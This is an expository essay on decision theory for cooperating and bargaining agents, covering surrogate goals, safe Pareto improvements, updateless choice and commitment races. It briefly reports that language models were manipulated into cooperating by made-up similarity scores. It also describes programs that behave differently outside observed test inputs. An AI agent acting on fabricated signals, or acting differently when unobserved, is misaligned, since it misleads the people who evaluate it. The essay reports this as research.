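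Oesterheld and colleagues model this by supposing that both players always try to force the other's reading to zero and sometimes succeed. When an attempt fails, the other player's policy gets the usual reading, and that player never learns of the attempt. Suppose both thresholds are 1 and Ann considers a policy that never gives. She would get $3 if her attempt succeeded and nothing if it failed, compared with $2 for cooperating. Full cooperation therefore remains an equilibrium in the dollar game as long as attempts succeed no more than two thirds of the time. If they always succeed, every reading is zero whatever policies the players submit, and the only equilibrium is for both to keep.

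Cooperation breaks down more easily if only Ann can fake. Her own policy then gets accurate readings, so when she lowers her threshold slightly, she saves 2*x* dollars as before but loses 3*x* only when her fake fails. She therefore gains on average from lowering it if her fakes succeed more than a third of the time.

A label that has no connection to the policy is easier still to fake. If Ann's agent can wear any badge, Ben gains nothing by giving only to agents with a matching one, because an agent that always keeps can wear it too, so in equilibrium both keep. Evolving populations can still maintain some cooperation this way for a time. A badge whose wearers happen to help each other spreads until a defector with the same badge takes over, and by then another badge may be spreading. Biologists call a more robust version the green beard effect. A single gene gives its carriers a green beard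 and makes them help anyone else who has one, which works only if nobody can grow the beard without the gene.

Measuring the policies themselves is safer, but players can still fake similarity if the measurement covers only some situations. As the previous section explained, cooperation disappears if players can always substitute a program that looks the same and acts differently. In an example from Duclaux and colleagues, an observer sees only how a program responds to a set of test inputs, so the player who submitted the program can change its behavior on every other input without being noticed. Testing deters this only if the program can't distinguish the real game from a test.

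Faking a similarity score is even easier when the other player ignores where the score came from. Kundu and colleagues told language models that their similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models tested this way, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated such scores as noise, and even then DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67% when the score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could manipulate agents with made-up scores. They also cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

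## Instructing delegates so that conflict costs less

Readable code and similarity scores can produce cooperation in the dollar game, but they help less in a dispute where each side wants the other to give way. If both sides use stubborn delegates, they may end up in a fight neither wanted. One proposal is to let the delegates bargain as stubbornly as before but make the fight harmless.

### Something harmless for the delegate to protect

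Suppose a gang demands $10,000 from Ann and threatens to burn down her shop, which is worth $200,000. Ann leaves such matters to her manager, who pays 70% of the time. If he refuses, the gang burns down the shop, which costs the gang $5,000. Ann now tells him to act as if the gang burning $4,900 of its own money were exactly as bad as losing the shop. If he gives in to both threats equally often, the gang does slightly better by threatening to burn its own money.

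| What the gang threatens to burn | Ann's average loss | The gang's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's shop | $67,000 | $5,500 |
| Its own money | $7,000 | $5,530 |

The manager is as easy to extort as before, but when he refuses, only the gang's banknotes burn. Keeping them from burning is a surrogate goal, which the manager pursues although Ann doesn't care about it. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. Tobias Baumann coined the term in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) and described the surrogate goal as a "honeypot" for threats.

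If the manager never pays when the gang threatens to burn banknotes, the gang will go back to threatening the shop. If he pays more readily than before, extortion becomes more profitable and Ann can expect more of it. He has to strike this balance without knowing much about the gang. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener that alone knows how much carrying out each threat would hurt it, for example by damaging its reputation. A gang known for arson might lose standing by burning its own cash. To get that gang to threaten cash instead of the shop, the manager would have to give in to cash threats more often, and every other gang would profit too.

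### The Demand Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) turned the idea into a general theory. In its main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country leaves the decision to a delegate, Alice or Bob, whose judgment it trusts more than its own. Each delegate can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell.

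| | Bob demands, armed | Bob refrains, armed | Bob demands, unarmed | Bob refrains, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice demands, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Alice refrains, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Alice demands, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Alice refrains, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each armed option beats each unarmed option whatever the other country does, so both delegates will arm. This leaves a game of chicken in which war breaks out if both demand the desert.

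The countries can instead tell their delegates to leave the armies at home and to play for these payoffs:

| | Bob demands, unarmed | Bob refrains, unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Alice demands, unarmed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Alice refrains, unarmed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both delegates now demand the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1. But the countries pay Alice and Bob as if each country had got −3, so conflicting demands are as bad for the delegates as war would have been. Alice and Bob face the same choice as before except for the labels, so Oesterheld and Conitzer expect them to demand or refrain exactly when they would have with armies.

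| What the delegates would have done with armies | What they do without armies | Countries' payoffs before | Countries' payoffs now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Alice demands | Only Alice demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob demands | Only Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

No row is worse for either country. Oesterheld and Conitzer call instructions like these a safe Pareto improvement. If Π(*G*) is the outcome when the delegates play game *G*, and *u*ᵢ is principal *i*'s true payoff, then new game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* when, for every principal, it is certain that:

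*u*ᵢ(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*))

The countries don't need to know how likely war was. Each gains 4 times the chance of war, whatever that chance is:

| Alice demands | Bob demands | Chance of war by default | Average payoffs by default | Average payoffs with the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 6.25% | 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 1 |
| 80% | 50% | 40% | −0.3, −0.9 | 1.3, 0.7 |
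| 100% | 100% | 100% | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |

Whether a country will sign an ordinary treaty depends on what it expects to happen without one. If Aliceland expects Bob to back down, it expects a payoff of 2 and will refuse to split the desert for a payoff of 1. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that in chicken both sides may expect to win, so no agreement on a particular outcome looks good to both. Either side may also pretend to expect a win to get better terms. Both countries can agree to the new instructions even if each is sure it will win.

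Aliceland and Bobbesia have to make their instructions conditional on each other's, because otherwise Bobbesia could send an army into undefended Aliceland and gain 5. Each country can tell its delegate to play the new game if the other country's instructions match, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. This is a program equilibrium because a country that departs from the scheme then gets at most 0, while one that follows it never gets less than 0.

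### Will the delegates play the two games alike?

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that they never choose a strictly dominated act and would play the same way if it weren't available. This becomes doubtful if the delegates can make commitments of their own or meet repeatedly. The second is that, when no strictly dominated acts are left, delegates play *isomorphic* games in matching ways. Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the acts turns one into the other, possibly after multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them.

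Labels can affect how real people play. Thomas Schelling argued that players often coordinate on whatever stands out, and an army on the border stands out more than a visiting head of state. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects play should be part of the game's description, and they assume there is no such context. This assumption simplifies the theory, but replacing an army with a visit changes the kind of context it excludes.

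Alice can also see that a clash of unarmed demands does no harm. If she cares about her country and not her fee, demanding is better for her whatever Bob does. If Bob still goes by his contract, he then refrains from demanding, and Aliceland gets 2. Each country would therefore like to send a delegate who secretly doesn't mind such a clash, and has reason to suspect that the other has done so.

### Bargaining harder when conflict is cheap

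Even if both delegates take the substitute seriously, their principals know it is harmless. Suppose Aliceland can appoint either a hawk, who always demands, or a dove, who always refrains, and Bob demands with probability *q*:

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 2 − 5*q* | 1 − *q* |
| New instructions | 2 − *q* | 1 − *q* |

In the original game, the hawk is the better choice only if *q* is below one quarter. With the new instructions, the hawk is better by 1 whatever *q* is. Economists call this problem moral hazard, as when people with fire insurance are less careful with matches.

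In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests two conditions that a cautious counterpart might insist on. Participation independence means that a side makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part, so Bobbesia can't weaken its bargaining position by signing. But Aliceland might appoint a hawk because it expects Bobbesia to sign, and the hawk might demand the desert whether or not Bobbesia does. If Bobbesia doesn't sign, the hawk arrives with an army and there may be a real war that a dove would have avoided. Foreknowledge independence rules this out by requiring Aliceland to make the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that Bobbesia wouldn't sign. The Center hasn't settled which condition is necessary.

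Sauerberg and Oesterheld use a different scheme that avoids much of the problem. It relies on token games, which they introduced in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). Take a version of chicken in which Ben can also concede, which gives Ann 8 and him 0 whatever she does. Ben would always rather swerve, so he never concedes by default. The players now each write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper and reveal the slips together, having bound themselves to act on the result as follows:

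| Slips | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What Ann and Ben then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Ann "dare", Ben "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Ben concedes and Ann pays him 3 |
| Ann "swerve", Ben "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Ben concedes and Ann pays him 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Ben concedes and Ann pays him 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The players actually receive these payoffs, so nobody has to treat a harmless event as a disaster. Someone choosing between a hawk and a dove to fill in the slip would also rank them as before. But Ann and Ben need a way to enforce the payments, and they still crash in five out of twelve clashes. The threat of a crash has to stay real to keep them as cautious as they were.

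### The gap in the justification

A principal might do better with a different commitment. If Aliceland alone can publicly bind its delegate, it can order Alice to demand the desert with an army. Bob's best reply is to refrain, and Aliceland gets 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer raise this objection to schemes in which only one side commits. They answer that the other side may resist such a commitment out of fairness or to protect its reputation, but has little reason to resist a change that leaves it no worse off. When both sides can commit, each may rush to commit first. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton note that aggressive commitments might be more credible, and therefore more attractive, when the two sides can read each other's decision procedures.

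Oesterheld later described a more general version of this problem as a gap in the justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements. As the Center on Long-Term Risk explains his argument, the new instructions are better than the default of telling the delegates to play the original game as well as they can, but not necessarily better than every other instruction, such as an order to send the army. It isn't clear why a principal who could give any of these orders should compare the new instructions only with the default.

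Oesterheld suggests, among other things, adopting the surrogate goal first and only then considering other commitments. A delegate who makes those later commitments will then have something to lose if they lead to conflict. This is sensible advice, but a principal who would rather send the army has no obvious reason to decide in that order.

#### An improvement each side would choose for itself

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) lets each player start from any program, rather than a single default, and asks whether she would want to add renegotiation to it. A renegotiating program computes what the two original programs would do against each other. If that outcome is wasteful and both renegotiating programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they do what the original programs would have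 done.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben each use a program to arrange a meeting between them. The first slot is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, the second 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and the third 1 to each. If the programs don't agree on a slot, Ann and Ben both get 0. This happens if Ann's program accepts only the first slot and Ben's only the second. If both programs also accept the third as a fallback, Ann and Ben each get 1.

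Ann can expect to do at least as well with the fallback as without it, provided Ben's program doesn't treat hers worse for offering it. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain their programs won't be treated worse for this reason, and that players will renegotiate if they expect it to make no difference.

The players might still disagree about the improvement. Ann could propose that they take the first slot whenever they clash, and Ben could propose the second. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore have each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which may depend on the other program's set. The programs then use a fixed rule to choose an outcome that is in both sets. An outcome is efficient if it can't be made better for one player without hurting the other. If we also assume that the other side won't punish a player for adding certain fallbacks, each player is willing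 to guarantee both of them at least their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, which here is 1 each.

Ann can safely offer the third slot because Ben gets 1 from it, the same as he would get by accepting the first. If she offered a coin toss between the first two slots instead, he would expect 2, so he would gain by holding out. But the third slot doesn't give him a reason to accept the first either. He loses nothing by insisting on the second, and if he does, Ann gets 1 instead of 3. The Center's agenda acknowledges this weakness and proposes offering the fallback only to programs that don't bargain harder because of it. It also warns that Ben might base his demands on whether Ann uses such schemes at all, without looking at the details of her program.

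The guarantee isn't always worth having. In the Demand Game, invading an undefended country is efficient, because no other outcome helps the victim without hurting the invader. A country's lowest payoff from an efficient outcome is therefore −5, which is worse than war. The countries can still renegotiate a war into an unarmed standoff, but the theorem doesn't ensure they will.

### Who gains, and compared with what?

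If Alice and Bob would otherwise have gone to war, each country gains 4 from the new instructions. No outsider has to supply the money, unlike in the dollar game, where the experimenter does. The countries need enforceable contracts and some way to check for hidden armies. A causal decision theorist can sign such contracts, just as she can submit a FairBot. The gain depends on a correlation between what the delegates do in the new game and what they would have done in the original game, which they never play.

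The claim that nobody loses therefore rests on a comparison with a default that nobody observes. Suppose that without the scheme, Aliceland would have sent a hawk and Bobbesia, fearing war, a dove. Aliceland would have got 2 and Bobbesia 0. If the scheme rules out war, Bobbesia sends a hawk as well, and each gets 1. The instructions have worked as designed, since two hawks with armies would have got −3 each, but Aliceland gets 1 less than it would have without the scheme. Aliceland could refuse to sign unless Bobbesia sends the delegate it would have sent anyway, but Aliceland would have to find out which delegate that was.

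## Policies adopted before the facts are known

Aliceland and Bobbesia foresaw their dispute and had time to sign contracts about it. Sometimes an agent learns of a deal only when her payment is due, after the other party has predicted what she would do and acted on the prediction. By then it is too late to sign a contract, and paying won't change what the other party did. An updateless agent pays anyway if she would have signed a contract to do so beforehand, but causal and evidential decision theorists usually don't.

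### A lift out of the desert

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, Ann will die unless a passing driver takes her to the city. He wants $1,000, which she can only get from a cash machine once they arrive, and he will have no way to make her pay then. But he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying when she promises to pay. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

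Suppose the driver's mistakes are equally common in both directions:

| Ann's policy | Chance of a lift | Loss with a lift | Loss without one | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in the city | 99% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Keep the money | 1% | $0 | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |

Paying is the better policy as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

Once Ann reaches the city, though, she is safe whatever she does. A causal decision theorist sees that paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. An evidential decision theorist already knows that she survived, so paying would give her no good news to make up for the $1,000. Both keep the money. If they know themselves well enough to foresee this, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. Either would gladly sign an enforceable contract, but they have no way to make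 one in the desert.

Many people think Ann should obviously pay. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her choice with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million only if he expects Ann to leave the thousand when she sees that both boxes are full. In both cases, she gets something worth a million if she will predictably give up a thousand afterwards, yet most people would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the cases differently partly because cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved Ann's life. If so, the common view that she should pay is weaker evidence for updateless choice than it looks, because gratitude would be a reason to pay even if the driver had predicted nothing.

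### A coin that has already landed

Nesov devised a case where the person who pays has received nothing (*Counterfactual Mugging*, 2009). Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and predicts people perfectly, tells Ann that it tossed a fair coin that landed tails, so it is asking her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay after tails.

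| | Heads | Tails | Average in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann would pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Ann would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, Ann would have wanted to be someone who pays. But she hears about the game only after the coin has landed, so she had no chance to commit to paying beforehand. Nesov adds that she will never meet Omega again. This matters because, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, even causal decision theory seems to recommend paying if Omega keeps coming back. If the game is played only once, causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse.

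Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *q*, a policy of paying is better when (2*q* − 1) × $10,000 > $100, which is true when *q* is above 50.5%. This is the same rule, Δ·*b* > *c*, except that Δ is now how much more likely the reward is under a policy of paying than under a policy of refusing.

A commenter on Nesov's post offers a more everyday case. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them is the winner. The sellers call while Ann is out, and her friend Ben buys one for her with his own money. It loses, and he asks her for the $100. Most people would probably pay him. But others reply that Ben's friendship is worth keeping, and this is an ordinary reason to pay that Ann doesn't have with Omega. They add that it isn't clear Ben would have kept the winnings from her even if she wouldn't have covered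 a loss.

Paying is easier to accept in a symmetrical version of the mugging. Omega asks Ann for $100 however the coin lands, then pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. People who always pay gain $9,900, and people who never pay gain nothing. However, an evidential decision theorist may also pay, because paying after heads is good evidence that she would have paid after tails, and Omega has not yet paid out the $10,000.

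### The case for keeping to the policy

Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, described what became known as updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asked what an AI should output, given its own source code and a record of everything it has observed. An updateless agent ranks whole policies, where a policy assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe:

Value of policy π = Σ P(*w*) × U(π, *w*)

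The sum runs over the ways *w* the world might have turned out, and P(*w*) is the agent's probability for each before she observed anything. When Ann learns that the coin landed tails, she keeps heads in the sum and uses the fact only to look up what her policy prescribes for tails.

Yudkowsky and Soares give several arguments for choosing in this way. They say that if it would be rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had. They also think a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. An evidential decision theorist will pay not to see what is in Newcomb's boxes, but someone who keeps to the best policy has no reason to.

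Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on results. They argue that followers of every theory can agree it would be great news if a beloved daughter followed FDT, since she would get more of what she wanted. They find it strange that the correct theory of rationality might be one that parents should hide from their children.

Some philosophers deny that results like these count against a theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne studied cases in which people who follow standard decision theory, and can't bind themselves, make a sequence of choices that ends in disaster. They argued that a theory isn't at fault if its followers do badly only because they can't bind themselves. By that standard, causal decision theory isn't at fault when its follower dies in the desert, because she would have signed a contract if she could. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows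 that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. Both sides agree that the ability to bind oneself is valuable, but they disagree about whether someone who lacks it should act as though she had bound herself.

### A good disposition and a disastrous act

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks arguments from results confuse whether a disposition is desirable with whether it is rational to act on it. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* (2010) adapts an objection that Parfit made to David Gauthier, who held that it is rational to act on the dispositions one would want to have.

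Tom always carries out his threats, even when doing so harms him, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and tells his neighbour Joe that he will blow them both up unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them. Afterwards Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, and everyone can see this too, so Tom leaves him alone. One day Tom has a mental glitch and threatens Joe again. Joe ignores him, and the bomb kills them both.

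Chappell concludes that taking the pill was a good idea but ignoring the last threat was a terrible one. He applies the same distinction to Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer may envy the one-boxer's disposition, which led to the million, but she doesn't envy the choice to leave $1,000 behind. Ideally, she would have the disposition when the prediction is made and lose it before choosing.

Chappell would probably accept that Joe's policy was a good bet. If shining the shoes every day is as bad as losing $10 a day, and Joe values his life at $1,000,000, he should take the pill as long as Tom slips less often than about once every 270 years. Chappell's disagreement with his critics is over what Joe should do on the day Tom slips.

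One commenter on Nesov's post holds that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does something in a given situation had better do it when the time comes. This seems right about dispositions that predictors can read. If Joe could still decide to shine the shoes, he didn't have the disposition he relied on, and Tom would have seen that. Joe might adopt a subtler policy of ignoring threats except when Tom has had a glitch, but then Tom would have a reason to fake glitches. Joe therefore couldn't have had the protection without accepting some risk of dying for it, but that doesn't make dying over a pair of shoes any better for him.

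A commenter on Chappell's post objects that Joe only needs Tom to *believe* that he will ignore threats. With a neighbour who can't read minds, a reputation for ignoring threats would be enough, and Joe could quietly give in when the bomb was real. The argument for actually having the disposition is therefore strongest when the other party is hard to fool.

### Refusing to pay a blackmailer one dollar

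Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his main example, Ann has a secret that would ruin her, and she can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Functional decision theory may tell her to refuse, because the blackmailer would probably have left her alone if she were the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz thinks this is insane because Ann is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

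How often FDT gives this advice depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. Yudkowsky and Soares work through a case in which the demand is $1,000 and exposure would cost Ann $1,000,000. The blackmailer would suffer from exposure too, so she sends her demand only if she expects Ann to pay. If Ann would pay, she always gets the letter and loses $1,000. If she would refuse, she gets it only when the blackmailer makes a mistake:

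Average loss from refusing = chance of a mistake × $1,000,000

If the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of making a mistake, refusing costs an FDT agent $900 on average, so she refuses. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100, so she pays. If the demand is only $1, she refuses only if the blackmailer makes fewer than one mistake in a million. A commenter told Schwarz that he had overlooked this. Schwarz answered that a blackmailer could be that reliable, and that Ann would then accept ruin to save a dollar in the rare case where the blackmailer mispredicted her.

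Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also doubts that FDT agents do better in any sense that settles the dispute. As in Newcomb's problem, he compares people in the same situation, and among those holding a blackmail letter, the ones who pay do far better. FDT agents do better only if we count how rarely they receive such letters. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count that, but he would judge a theory by how well its followers do in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about.

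Some defenders of FDT reply that Ann can't be sure she is holding a real letter. If the blackmailer predicts people by simulating them, Ann might be in the simulation, and refusing there would prevent the real letter. The same reasoning gives a causal decision theorist a reason to pay Omega, if she cares about the person Omega is simulating. Schwarz answers that he is certain he is real. The reply also wouldn't help with a driver who only studies Ann's face instead of simulating her.

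#### Would the father have had children?

In Schwarz's other example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist at all. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if FDT advised against having children, he might well not exist. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have children, and that he ends up worse off than a causal decision theorist, who would enjoy a childless life.

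One commenter calls this comparison unfair because the causal decision theorist's existence was never at stake. Another argues that the father can't have faced quite the same choice unless his own existence depended on it in the same way, which raises the question of why the grandfather had children. Schwarz replies that the man only needs evidence that the choices were alike. Schwarz adds that he would have to see FDT properly applied before conceding. FDT is hard to apply properly while it has no settled account of what would be different if its own advice were different.

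#### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz would protect people from blackmail by giving them different preferences. Under causal decision theory (CDT), someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. Similarly, if Ann would feel worse about cheating the driver than about losing $1,000, then under CDT she should pay him, so she can sincerely promise to. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have solved such problems this way.

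This is a plausible account of how people actually get lifts. But pride still leads a victim to ruin herself if a careless blackmailer writes to her, just as the FDT agent does, although she at least gets what she prefers. A critic objects that changing preferences blurs the line between what an agent wants and how it should get it. Schwarz accepts that his altered agent would still take both transparent boxes, but he says such situations practically never arise.

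### Omega and No-mega

The comments on *Counterfactual Mugging* also introduce an opposing predictor called No-mega, which asks for nothing. It predicts whether Ann would pay if she met Omega and the coin landed tails, and it gives her $10,000 if she would refuse. Ann can't qualify for both predictors' rewards, because both depend on what she would do in the same situation.

Let *p* be the share of Ann's encounters that are with No-mega, with the rest being with Omega:

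Value of paying Omega = (1 − *p*) × $4,950

Value of refusing = *p* × $10,000

Paying is the better policy if *p* is below 4,950/14,950, or about 33.1%.

| Share of encounters with No-mega | Average if Ann would pay | Average if Ann would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4,950 | $0 |
| 10% | $4,455 | $1,000 |
| 33.1% | $3,311 | $3,311 |
| 50% | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| 100% | $0 | $10,000 |

By the time Omega asks for the $100, Ann knows which predictor she has met. If she is an updateless agent, she must still take No-mega into account. If she could ignore No-mega because it isn't there, she could also ignore the $10,000 because the coin didn't land heads. She has to base her decision on how common she thought each predictor was beforehand, and she may have had very little idea.

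Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best everywhere. They claim only that FDT seems to match or beat its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. No-mega is unfair by this standard because it rewards Ann for what she would do in a different problem. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, since the result depends on what is already in the box. He doesn't think any neutral definition of fairness would give FDT the advantage.

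#### Drivers who strand their own passengers

An opposed predictor can also have an ordinary motive. Suppose some drivers secretly strand travellers in the desert so that they can charge for rescuing them. They bother only with people who will pay afterwards, so those who would keep their money are safe from them but die if they get stranded by accident. Let *a* be the chance of an accident and *k* the chance of meeting a crooked driver. If both kinds of driver predict perfectly and charge the same fare:

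Average loss from paying = (*a* + *k*) × fare

Average loss from keeping the money = *a* × $1,000,000

With a fare of $1,000, paying is the better policy unless crooked drivers are more than 999 times as common as accidents. With a fare of $500,000, paying is the worse policy if crooked drivers are more common than accidents. Ann would do best to pay only honest drivers, but crooked drivers would then have a strong reason to appear honest.

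One forum user, discussing a similar example, guessed that there is "some kind of No-Free-Lunch theorem" for agents whose surroundings respond to how they make decisions, but offered no proof. The theorem would show that nobody can pick the best way to decide without knowing which predictors are common. It is easy to show the weaker claim that, for any given theory, a predictor could punish its followers, much as a troll can punish any given program. The conjecture is more interesting if it covers only predictors that have a reason to act as they do, like the crooked drivers, but in that form it might be false, since honest drivers may be far more common.

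### Racing to commit

A policy is useful against a predictor only if the agent settles on it early enough. When two agents predict each other, both may rush to commit. Daniel Kokotajlo named this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He argues that agents who care only about consequences are both bullies and cowards, since they make threats they expect to work and give in to threats they believe. Each therefore wants to commit first.

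In the game of chicken, Ann can commit to driving straight by throwing her steering wheel out of the window. If Ben sees this, he swerves, so with the earlier payoffs she gets 7 and he gets 2. If both throw out their wheels before looking, they crash and get nothing. If both wait and then play the mixed equilibrium, each gets 14/3 on average.

| | Ben commits | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ann commits | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
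| Ann waits | 2, 7 | 4.67, 4.67 |

Choosing whether to commit is itself a game of chicken, played before the original game. If *c* is the chance that Ben commits, Ann gets 7(1 − *c*) by committing and 2*c* + 4.67(1 − *c*) by waiting, so she should commit if *c* is below 7/13, or about 54%. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each commits with that probability. The option to commit makes both worse off, because each averages 3.23 instead of 4.67, and they crash in about 31% of games, compared with 11% when the wheels were bolted on.

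Kokotajlo stresses that the race depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, rather than on clock time. If Ann works out that Ben has committed to daring, she will swerve, and may wish she had committed before she thought about him.

Even reasonable commitments can clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, but each judges demands by a different bargaining-theory formula. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100, and Ben can't use more than $50. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, so Ann gets $66.67 and Ben gets $33.33. If Ann has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Ben to the Nash solution, each will see the other as a bully. Conditional commitments, like those of the programs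 that read each other's code, can prevent conflict only if their conditions are compatible.

Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit first pushes even intelligent agents to commit before they are wise enough to see this coming and think longer. He is also glad that people can't easily bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Kokotajlo himself once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later relieved that the resolution hadn't bound him.

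#### Committing in ignorance

The researcher Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updateless agents aren't immune to such races, even though they never need to bind themselves. An updateless agent still has to decide which facts to let her actions depend on. If Ann's policy is to swerve whenever Ben has committed to daring, Ben can exploit it by committing. She can prevent this with a policy of daring regardless, but they crash if he has chosen the same policy. Which policy is better depends on what she believed about Ben at the start. If Ann and Ben each start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the other will commit, both will dare, and they will crash every time.

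Defenders of updateless choice point out that it doesn't require anyone to avoid information. An updateless agent can learn whatever she likes and respond as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says the earlier self must choose the response while knowing less, and agents with different starting beliefs may choose responses that clash. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) adds that an agent in a hurry may not have thought of every possibility. She may, for example, commit to a bargaining policy before it occurs to her that others have different ideas of fairness.

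It is also unclear how far back the earlier self should be. Soto imagines a version of the mugging in which Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, asking for money if the digit is even and offering the reward if it is odd. Before working out the digit, Ann has the same reason to favour paying as before a coin toss. To still favour paying after finding that the digit is even, she has to give weight to a world in which arithmetic came out differently. Predicting Ben is a similar calculation, so an agent who tries to be updateless about everything she could work out may have to commit before thinking about him at all.

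An agent who responds to what she learns avoids the worst result in chicken. If she sees Ben's steering wheel fly out of the window, she swerves and gets 2. Soto compares her to a gambler who stakes only part of her money on each bet, and so lasts longer than one who stakes everything on the bet with the highest average return. He adds that she may still lose most of what she has to people who exploit her. Any driver who knows she will swerve will throw out his wheel, and she will get 2 every time.

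## Cooperation with agents too far away to reach

Agents in galaxies that will never exchange a signal can't watch each other, but some of them may reason alike, which is all that Hofstadter's argument for cooperating with strangers requires. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) applied the argument to such agents. If Ann promotes something that distant agents value, her choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are promoting what she values. The idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

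Oesterheld starts with a variant of Hofstadter's game. Twenty people who think alike about such puzzles each send in a letter. A "C" gives each of the other nineteen $2, and a "D" gives the sender $5. Everyone gets $38 if all send C and $5 if all send D, but D is always $5 better for the sender. By the evidential formula, sending C is better when:

19 × $2 × Δ > $5

Δ therefore has to be above about 0.13. With a thousand players it would only have to be above 0.0025, and in a large enough universe almost any correlation would be enough if each agent cared about a different bank account, as the players in this game do. But many distant agents may want the same things as Ann, and that greatly affects whether a small correlation is enough.

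### What the argument assumes

Oesterheld assumes that the universe is big enough to contain many agents we can never observe or affect. He calls such a universe a multiverse, whether it consists of the parallel branches that some physicists see in quantum mechanics or of ordinary space that extends far enough. Some of its inhabitants must think about problems like this one much as we do but want different things, because agents who all wanted the same things would have nothing to compromise over.

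Distant agents must also care about what happens in places they will never visit. We can't give ice cream to a distant agent who wants to eat some. But if she wants there to be green triangles in our region because she finds them funny, we can draw them. Both examples come from the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*.

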